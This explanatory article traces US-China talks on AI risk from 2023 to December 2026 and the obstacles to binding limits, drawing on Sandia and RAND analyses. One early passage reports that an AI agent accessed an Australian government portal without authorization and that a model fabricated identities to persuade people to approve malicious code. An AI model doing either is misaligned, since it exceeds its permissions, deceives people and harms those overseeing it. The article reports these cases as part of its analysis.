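# Obstacles to US-China cooperation on AI risks: trust, Taiwan and verification

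## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

Cooperation between the United States and China on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is recent and limited. As of December 2026, it consists of a few official meetings, a planned channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and two presidential understandings that people should stay in charge of certain military decisions. The two countries lead the world in AI and are also military rivals, which gives both of them reasons to talk but also to hold back. They have no AI treaty. None of their announced commitments limits what either country may build, and they have announced no way to check each other's compliance.

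A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers produce such a model in a training run, which can last months on thousands of specialized chips. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks that include both officials and outsiders such as scholars or company staff Track 1.5, and talks between outsiders only Track 2. Every meeting in the chronology below was Track 1, but unofficial talks also take place. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) values Track 2 because scholars and retired officers can keep discussing risk assessment and crisis decisions, and the expert consensus they build may later support official talks.

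### The risks under discussion

American and Chinese officials and scholars repeatedly raise the same few dangers. One is misuse by people who answer to no government, such as criminals or terrorists who use a model to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. China's president, Xi Jinping, told President Donald Trump in September 2026 that the two countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as translated in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A Tsinghua University scholar, whose views are summarized in the newsletter AI Safety in China, likewise warns that AI could give non-state groups abilities they used to lack in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such groups can attack either country with a model from either country. The two governments still blame each other for this danger. Treasury Secretary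 Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

Developers can also lose control of a system, so that it does things they did not intend and they notice late or cannot stop it. ChinaTechNews describes two cases from the months before the September summit, both involving American companies. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, got into an Australian government portal without authorization. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither case involved China, but a system that behaves this way on the open internet can affect other countries.

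The last danger is accident and escalation between the two militaries. An AI-guided aircraft that strays, or a software agent that breaks into the other country's network on its own, can look like a deliberate attack, and the side affected may have little time to find out whether it was one. The Tsinghua scholar warns of this misreading, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic", and recommends narrower work: technical exchanges on how to evaluate a model's safety, scenario exercises, a shared vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents. Most of what the two governments have agreed since 2023 is narrow work of this kind.

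### Four levels of cooperation

Agreements about AI differ in how much each side has to give up. From easiest to hardest, there are four levels.

1. Talks. Officials exchange views on risks. Each side spends some time and perhaps reveals a little about its own thinking, and either can walk away at no cost.
2. Warning channels. Each government undertakes to tell the other promptly about a serious incident. For this to work they need people at both ends, a common idea of what counts as an incident, and some willingness to admit to trouble.
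3. Declarations of restraint. A government promises not to do a particular thing, such as letting an AI system decide on a nuclear strike. It gives up an option, but the other side has only its word for it.
4. Binding limits with checks. Both governments accept a rule, for instance a ceiling on the compute that may go into a single model, and they also accept verification, which means collecting and judging evidence, without relying on a party's word, that it is keeping the agreement.

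### First contacts under Biden, 2023–2024

The United States and China first agreed to hold government talks on AI on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, during the San Francisco summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the American account, the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Both governments had attended the first AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom two weeks earlier, along with many others. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), an analysis from an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, traces the formal bilateral talks to November 2023.

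The talks took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, delegations met in Geneva for what Xu and Yang (2024), in the state newspaper China Daily, called the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the two countries. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the bodies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Diplomatic and national security officials therefore led the two delegations, which would change in 2026.

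Afterward the Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In diplomatic usage, "candid" usually means that people disagreed. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and it presented open lines of communication on AI safety as part of "responsibly managing competition". The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and it asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

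The meeting produced no joint statement. According to China-US Focus, it also produced no concrete decisions or deliverables, and observers had expected none, though both governments said they were satisfied with the chance to exchange views. Nathaniel Fick, then the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, thought the new channel would help the two countries find areas to work together while they competed elsewhere. In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing, and the two sides agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round did not take place before Biden left office. Sandia National Laboratories judged the results of the whole process to be modest.

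On 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two presidents had jointly named something that AI should not do. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this point and add that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the satellites, radars, data links and planning tools used to inform a president and transmit the order. An AI system could filter early-warning data or rank the options without breaching the statement, provided a person made the final decision. Some Chinese scholars consider this limited scope realistic. Tsinghua CISS argues that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unachievable, that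 such systems may bring benefits, and that the two sides should look for red lines both can accept. It is also unclear whether anyone could verify compliance with even this narrow commitment.

### The restart under Trump, 2025–2026

After returning to office in January 2025, Trump first met Xi on 30 October, at an air base near Busan, South Korea. They mainly discussed trade. According to the Chinese account, Xi mentioned AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The two governments announced no AI commitment.

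Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to a statement on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. Biden and Xi had made roughly the same promise at Woodside two and a half years earlier.

The Beijing summit also produced a broader formula for relations, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists first among the results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* warns in the rest of its title that the two countries define the phrase differently. The same analysis concludes that the two governments appear to have excluded AI, advanced semiconductors,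 military technology, Taiwan and export controls from the Board of Trade, a new body where they negotiate tariffs on "non-sensitive goods". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, specialists called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

The trade negotiators nevertheless ended up handling AI. On 4 September 2026, Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. But when the delegations met in New York on Sunday 20 September, AI was one subject among several. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. The report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, published by China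 Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the trade discussions in some detail and covers AI in one short sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That qualifier makes the claim compatible with the earlier talks in Geneva.

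The lead negotiators at Geneva came from the National Security Council and the foreign ministry, while those in New York were the people who negotiate tariffs. This change brings AI closer to the two presidents, since Bessent and He report to them on the most active part of the relationship. It also means that AI risk is discussed alongside soybeans and import duties, so either side could offer concessions on one in exchange for gains on the other. None of the accounts of the New York talks mentions a defense official, although one of the main dangers under discussion is a military accident.

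During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, he and Trump agreed to make the AI talks a standing dialogue and to set up a channel for incidents. According to ChinaTechNews, in the preceding weeks the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. At first, Trump dismissed fears of existential risk from AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media attacked warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments had softened their positions by the time of the summit.

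### The September texts, line by line

Each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI in full. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

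| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
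| Channel | Agreement to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The two passages are nearly identical except for the name of the technology, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. After Geneva, the two sides had not managed to agree on a single common sentence. Their general description of the relationship also suggests joint negotiation. In May the White House had described strategic stability as resting on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

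The most visible difference is the term "SI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he wants all US documents to use the new term. The White House also said that the Chinese had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun was still speaking of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing may have accepted the American term, but it was not using it in its own English-language statements.

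The White House uses "SI", short for "superintelligence", to mean AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. In the White House's sense, the two texts cover the same subject, but a reader who takes the word in the researchers' sense could conclude that the Dialogue and the channel deal only with some future machine. The ambiguity could matter most for the channel, because two governments that use different names for incidents may also disagree about what counts as one. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz immediately pointed out that nobody had said which events would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other.

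The other differences are smaller. The White House described the Dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese ministry described an agreement to create it. "By November," unlike "in November," allows an earlier meeting.

According to the last point on the Chinese list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported a joint decision to speed up this work. The point does not mention AI, but if an AI-guided weapon malfunctioned near the other side's forces, commanders might well use this military line before the one the Treasury is setting up.

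Three days after Xi's visit ended, a reporter asked Guo whether a dialogue between two countries was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should remain the main channel, which was also China's position at Geneva. Beijing sees the bilateral talks as one venue among others and thinks limits on AI that bind every country should be set elsewhere.

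### Shenzhen, the November round and Miami

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the Dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarized the Dialogue's purpose as protecting both countries from AI's risks and preventing misunderstandings between them. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the agenda would include how to assess advanced models before their developers deploy them and how to maintain human oversight. Pre-deployment assessment is more technical than anything in the September texts. Bessent indicated that the two governments were still setting up the incident channel.

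Nine days later Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent gave the American account of what they agreed on AI in a CNBC interview on 20 November. By his account, both presidents thought that a person should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". They also agreed, he said, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described this as a shared view that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted the understanding among the main achievements of the trip and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

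Taken literally, these sentences describe promises that differ in scope. The first covers any military decision involving AI, even the targeting of a single drone. The second and third cover only major actions, and the third covers only their launch. A government could keep the third promise while letting AI systems run much of a battle that a person had started. Nobody has said publicly what makes an operation "major".

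The 2024 Lima statement referred to human *control* over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's account of Shenzhen reaches far beyond nuclear weapons but refers only to humans being *involved*. That is a weaker standard, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved.

The Reuters report quotes no Chinese official on the Shenzhen understanding, but the story is about an American interview, so this is not evidence that China disagrees or has kept quiet. Earlier Chinese statements support part of what Bessent described. China's own account of Lima included human control over nuclear use, and ChinaTechNews reported that Vice-President Han Zheng called for a "people-centered approach" to AI at the United Nations in September 2026. Neither statement extends human involvement to all major military operations, and the Chinese list from the Washington summit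 does not mention the subject. Until a Chinese text with wording equivalent to Bessent's is available, the understanding is best treated as one government's report of a joint position. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is also unclear whether the Dialogue met in November, as both September texts had foreseen. The round was still to come on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 5 December, there is no known public confirmation that delegations have met since. They may have met quietly around the summit, or the date may have slipped. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen may also have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times read the American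 wording that way in September, taking "by November" to mean the APEC meeting. If so, the Dialogue's second session was a few minutes of a leaders' meeting, and the two presidents probably did not discuss pre-release model testing in much detail.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth and final meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. AsiaOne describes an agenda of two unfinished trade issues, the tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. It mentions no planned AI announcement. Bessent said only that the administration approached the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

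### Where each agreement stands

| Occasion | What the two sides agreed | Level | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Talks | Led to one round, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration of restraint | In both governments' accounts; no checks announced |
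| Busan, October 2025 | Nothing specific on AI | None | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Talks | Led to the New York talks of 20 September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A standing AI (or SI) Dialogue | Talks | November round unconfirmed |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI (or SI) incidents | Warning channel | Still in preparation on 10 November |
| Washington, September 2026 | To conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication | Warning channel, not specific to AI | Due "as soon as possible" |
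| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Declaration of restraint | Known from Bessent's account; no checks announced |

The two countries have no agreement at the fourth level. Biden and Xi issued a declaration of restraint in 2024, almost two years before their countries agreed to build a warning channel. That order is surprising if declarations of restraint are harder to agree on than warning channels. The likely reason is that a declaration without checks requires very little of a president on the day he makes it, while a warning channel needs staff, definitions and, eventually, an official willing to call the rival government and report that something has gone wrong.

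## Which obstacles do Sandia, RAND and the Centre for Future Generations identify?

Sandia National Laboratories and RAND, two American research institutions, give different reasons why the United States and China find it hard to go beyond talks and declarations. Sandia focuses on what the two governments disagree about, while RAND, a nonprofit policy research institution, focuses on what each could gain or lose by cooperating. Both write for American policymakers and judge cooperation by whether it serves American interests. The comparison below draws no conclusions about the position of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

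### Sandia's position and interests

Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman wrote the analysis for Sandia National Laboratories in April 2025, when the new Trump administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue the AI talks. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Sandia also houses the Cooperative Monitoring Center, which has worked on confidence-building and treaty monitoring since 1994, including with Russian scientists.

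Camp and Bachman recommend that this center prepare official talks on military AI, host unofficial ones, and study whether an international AI body would be in the American interest. The center's experience is relevant to all three tasks, but the recommendation would also give their own laboratory more work.

### Competition between the two AI industries

Camp and Bachman begin with industrial rivalry. Until January 2025, most observers thought Chinese developers of language models were years behind American ones. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download, copy and run it. Camp and Bachman judged R1 to be on a par with American alternatives, though DeepSeek had used less money and compute to develop it. Trump called the release a "wakeup call" for American industry. That month he also announced Stargate, a $500 billion private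 investment in AI infrastructure, and ordered the removal of regulatory barriers to AI development.

Camp and Bachman infer from these events that both sides may be reluctant to accept governance measures, particularly ones that limit companies. They also describe the rivalry as dangerous, because developers in a hurry may neglect safety research. If both points are right, competition makes limits more useful but also makes governments less willing to accept them.

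Events in 2026 support the part of the inference that concerns limits. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Twelve days later he led the American side at the AI talks in New York, so competition had not prevented talks. The Center wanted the talks to cover the pace of development too. Its proposals included an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns and a definition of the kind of security threat that would justify slowing frontier development later. Agreeing on a definition would not oblige either country to slow down now, which might make it easier to accept.

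### Who should write the global rules?

The second obstacle on Sandia's list is a disagreement over the United Nations. China has argued since at least 2023 that the UN should be the main channel for developing and overseeing AI rules. Camp and Bachman find calls for a central UN role in Chinese policy documents from 2019 to 2024, along with calls for a larger voice for developing countries and respect for each country's own policies and values. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China also supported discussions within the UN about a new international institution to govern AI.

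The United States has often preferred smaller groups. The table shows the main initiatives up to early 2025, as Camp and Bachman describe them.

| Initiative | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 2019 | Original adherent | Has not adhered |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
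| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, November 2023 | Proposed it | Declined to sign |
| Hiroshima Process of the G7 group of large democracies, 2023 | Took part | Not a G7 member |
| First UN resolution on AI, March 2024 | Sponsored it | Co-sponsored it |
| UN resolution on developing countries' access to AI, July 2024 | Supported it | Sponsored it |
| Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, September 2024 | Signed | Took no part in the negotiations |
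| Statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025 | Declined to sign | Signed |

The US and China have both joined three of the same initiatives, two at the UN and one at Bletchley Park, but none is legally binding. The only binding text in the table is the Council of Europe's convention, which China did not help draft. The convention requires its members to take part in monitoring whether they comply, but it has no enforcement mechanism.

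According to Camp and Bachman, China probably favors the UN to keep the United States from controlling global AI safety standards. The table suggests that China may also favor the UN because the G7 excludes it, while at the UN it has a vote and can appeal to many developing countries.

It is also unsettled what a UN body would do. Some people have proposed an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Camp and Bachman cite critics who reply that AI, unlike nuclear material, is intangible and that it poses no existential threat comparable to a nuclear weapon. The objection about intangibility still stands, but the one about the threat no longer reflects the concerns that drive diplomacy. By September 2026, fear of catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the two presidents' agenda,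 according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed an AI office within the UN Secretariat, which would be much smaller than a new agency. It did not explicitly endorse a new agency. The Biden administration promoted resolutions at the UN but never took an official position on creating one. Camp and Bachman expected the Trump administration to resist giving any international organization power over American companies.

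The administration has since moved further in that direction. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set international rules, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* in China Focus, a publication at the University of California San Diego. China Focus concludes that the two countries are further apart on AI governance policy than at any time in the past decade, partly because Washington has replaced "safety" with "security" in the names of institutions. It reads the change as a shift from a danger that both countries share to an advantage to pursue. A change of name is thin evidence, and the September agreements on a standing dialogue and an incident channel are evidence against the conclusion. It fits the dispute over global rules better than it fits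 direct relations between the two governments.

China may not gain much from the American withdrawal. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, predicted that China's influence within international organizations would grow, but that the organizations themselves might lose influence.

The dispute has lasted through 2026, but it did not prevent the September agreements. Beijing joined the bilateral Dialogue and within days repeated that the UN should be the main channel. Two governments can run an incident line without deciding who writes rules for everyone else. If they agreed to limit the compute used for a single model, however, companies in other countries could exceed the limit. Washington and Beijing would want those countries to join, and would have to agree on where to negotiate with them. So far the UN question has mainly been an obstacle to rules that need more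 than two participants, though Camp and Bachman treat it as an obstacle to cooperation in general.

### Different values

The last obstacle in Sandia's analysis is disagreement over the purpose of AI rules. Under Biden, the United States worked with the G7 and the European Union on rules meant to protect democracy and human rights. China emphasizes national sovereignty, and it has used AI for domestic surveillance, including of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Camp and Bachman think this difference probably hindered earlier attempts to agree on common standards.

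They also expected it to matter less under Trump, who had revoked Biden's main order on AI. The replacement order's stated goals are "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", and it has no specific language on democracy or human rights. Their expectation has held so far. The September texts deal with risks, benefits and incidents, which a democracy and a one-party state can discuss without endorsing each other's political system.

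Sovereignty could still become an obstacle later, because a government that insists on respect for its own practices may not want foreign inspectors or monitoring equipment in its data centers. Camp and Bachman do not discuss this possibility.

### Sandia's four recommendations, and what happened to them

Camp and Bachman offer a menu of options for the US government. The last is a fallback in case cooperation with China proves impossible.

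1. Open an official dialogue on military AI, with senior participants from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department.
2. Hold a summit between the two presidents, with AI at the top of the agenda.
3. Bring more scientists and company experts into Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks, with the US national laboratories as hosts.
4. Work with allies, in particular the United Kingdom and Japan.

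Camp and Bachman assumed that Trump did not want to burden AI companies, so they argued that a US-China dialogue should concentrate on armed forces and leave commercial AI alone. They noted that China had submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons convention in 2021. They also thought the two governments could make progress issue by issue, as Biden and Xi did in Lima in 2024.

Camp and Bachman describe the Lima statement too broadly, however. They say the two presidents agreed not to give AI "control of nuclear weapons systems", and elsewhere they call the statement an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control. The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so a new military dialogue would have less to build on than they suggest.

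According to Bessent, the two presidents found common ground on military AI, as Camp and Bachman had hoped, but they did so in Shenzhen rather than in the Dialogue, which trade officials lead. Commercial AI was not excluded, since the Dialogue's agenda includes assessing companies' models.

Camp and Bachman were more accurate about summits, writing that a meeting of the presidents would work best for symbolic announcements or as a starting point for detailed talks. The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026 fit that description. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington meeting ended without a formal AI agreement. Nothing suggests that Sandia's advice brought these meetings about.

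Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds an obstacle missing from Sandia's list: the agencies that would have to carry out a summit agreement may be unable to do so. Someone must evaluate models, define the thresholds for action, reconcile economic and security interests, and authorize the next step. Otherwise, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in Washington, where agency leadership changes heavily with each administration. The Asia Society still considers distrust and strategic competition fundamental, and uses bureaucratic weakness to explain why cooperation can fail even when the leaders want it. The unfinished incident channel is an early example of this risk.

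The recommendation on unofficial talks addresses a gap in expertise. American and Chinese participants had held at least eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI since 2022, but only two focused on the safety and governance of frontier models. Most of the participants came from foreign policy or the military. Camp and Bachman argue that engineers and company staff would identify technical problems that diplomats miss, and that companies might worry less about regulation if they had helped to shape the discussion. They also praise a glossary of AI terms from talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS. Such a glossary could help to define "incidents", a term the September texts leave undefined.

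The advice about allies assumed that talks with China might collapse, which had not happened by December 2026. Britain had agreed in 2024 to test AI models jointly with the United States, and also refused to sign the Paris statement. Japan had led the G7's Hiroshima Process and shared American concerns about DeepSeek. Cooperation with either country could improve methods for testing models, but it would not restrain a Chinese developer or warn Washington of an accident in China.

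### RAND's argument from incentives

RAND does much of its research for the US government and runs a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The race between the United States and China will probably intensify as developers approach AGI, according to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House and RAND commissioned.

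In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described to a US Senate subcommittee five problems that AGI could create: a sudden decisive weapon, a broad shift in national power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability during the race to develop AGI. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace.

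In August 2025, RAND researchers published a paper on the incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation that these problems create. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter, summarizes their argument. The United States and China are rivals that distrust each other, and the risk of conflict could rise if either achieved AGI. Both would then have a reason to reduce that risk, and "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both better off. The researchers do not expect this shared interest to produce cooperation by itself. They call for deliberate and careful diplomacy to begin right away, before the rivalry leads to a war that both countries could have avoided.

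The balance of interests differs by problem. The table shows a balance inferred from the nature of each problem, not RAND's findings.

| Problem | Where interests overlap | Where they clash |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden decisive weapon | Neither wants to be attacked, or to attack first out of fear | Each wants the weapon first and has reason to hide how close it is |
| Shift in national power | Both would suffer from a very abrupt economic upheaval | One country's relative gain is the other's loss |
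| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists could attack either country | Each would like the other to bear the cost of restricting its models |
| AI systems acting independently | Neither benefits from a system that nobody controls | Careful testing takes time, and the more careful developer may fall behind |
| Instability during the race | Both want to avoid a war that begins with a misunderstanding | Secrecy can protect a lead, though it makes misunderstandings more likely |

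The first two problems, a decisive weapon and the distribution of national power, offer the least room for agreement because one side wants what the other fears. No public agreement covers either, and in 2026 the governments concentrated on the other problems. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that Treasury officials named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as an area for cooperation before the Beijing summit. Assessing models before release relates to the problem of systems that act independently, and the incident channel relates to instability.

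Cooperation can be risky even on a shared problem. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test that measures how well a model can hack could also help a developer train a model to hack.

RAND researchers have also built mathematical models of the race. In one, each country decides whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the advantage of being first against the risks it perceives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading. Such cooperation would be directed largely at third parties, like the Cold War campaign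 against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the two rivals could pursue it without limiting themselves.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND expert Mazarr, considers what might happen if one country believed that the other was about to achieve superintelligence. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, rather than the threats of preventive war that some strategists would use to deter a country from rushing to build it. Resilience, the ability to absorb a shock, depends least on trust because a country can build it alone, whereas restraint and assurance depend on what each government believes about the other's conduct.

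A more cautious RAND paper followed in May 2026, the month of the Beijing summit. According to the summary in *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks, the paper starts from the premise that keeping open the possibility of working with China in the future is in the American interest, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so. This is contingency planning for an opportunity that may not arrive, whereas the researchers of August 2025 wanted diplomacy to start immediately. The two positions are compatible, since a government can talk now and also prepare for closer work later.

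### Trust, Taiwan and verification

Sandia and RAND explain cooperation differently. Camp and Bachman write that participation in multilateral efforts has helped build mutual trust and has shown each government what the other is willing to discuss. If so, the American retreat from global forums should have damaged the bilateral talks. In RAND's account, the two governments still distrust each other but cooperate because both fear what would happen if they didn't. The events of 2026 fit RAND's account better, since the talks resumed while the dispute over global rules continued. But this is weak evidence, because talks and warning channels require little trust, far less than a binding limit would.

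Camp and Bachman do not mention Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. This is a serious omission because their first recommendation is to discuss military AI, and Taiwan is the most likely place for the two militaries to fight. They allow for "a significant deterioration in relations" but do not say what might cause one. In the summary of its August 2025 paper, RAND describes an "otherwise avoidable conflict" that grows out of competition over AI, without saying where it might start. A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons unrelated to AI and still end the AI talks.

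Verification is also missing from Sandia's list of obstacles, which is surprising for a laboratory with three decades of experience in monitoring treaties. Camp and Bachman mention that experience only as a qualification for hosting talks. They mostly recommend dialogue, which needs no inspectors, so the omission matters more for their diagnosis than for their recommendations. Even if the US and China settled their differences over the UN and over values, they might still be unable to accept a limit, because neither could tell whether the other was observing it.

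RAND researchers divide verification into six layers in separate work. Much of RAND's other writing concerns "assurance", which has two meanings. In RAND's work on the technical assurance of AI, it means evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In Mazarr's proposal, which is about relations between states, it means convincing a rival of one's intentions. Neither is verification, because a developer whose model passes every safety test can still secretly train a larger one, and a government can offer sincere assurances that its rival has no way to check.

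Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that verification can give countries more confidence that others are keeping shared safety commitments. They argue that this could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate.

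## Why might two governments that both fear AI risks still refuse to limit them?

Two governments can both want a limit on AI and still refuse one, because each would lose out if it kept the limit while the other did not. Trump and Xi both rejected slowing AI development shortly before they met in September 2026, according to the Fortune report *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). At the meeting, they agreed to keep discussing AI risks. Scholars of international relations explain such refusals with the security dilemma and the commitment problem.

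### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds by building up its own strength, which the first sees as a new threat, and both end up less secure. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis analyzed the problem in 1978 using ideas from game theory. Jervis argued that the spiral can continue even when every state would prefer peace.

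Two governments can push each other to develop AI faster even if neither has planned an attack. Suppose an American company trains a model to find weaknesses in American computer networks before criminals do. The same model can find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Beijing cannot tell from outside how Washington will use it. Beijing therefore supports a similar Chinese model, which American officials then cite as a reason to move faster.

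The commitment problem is that both sides would gain from a deal but neither can credibly promise to keep it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would leave one worse off. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. A company that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, but no court can force the United States or China to keep an agreement about AI. If either country could break it secretly, that country might face no consequences.

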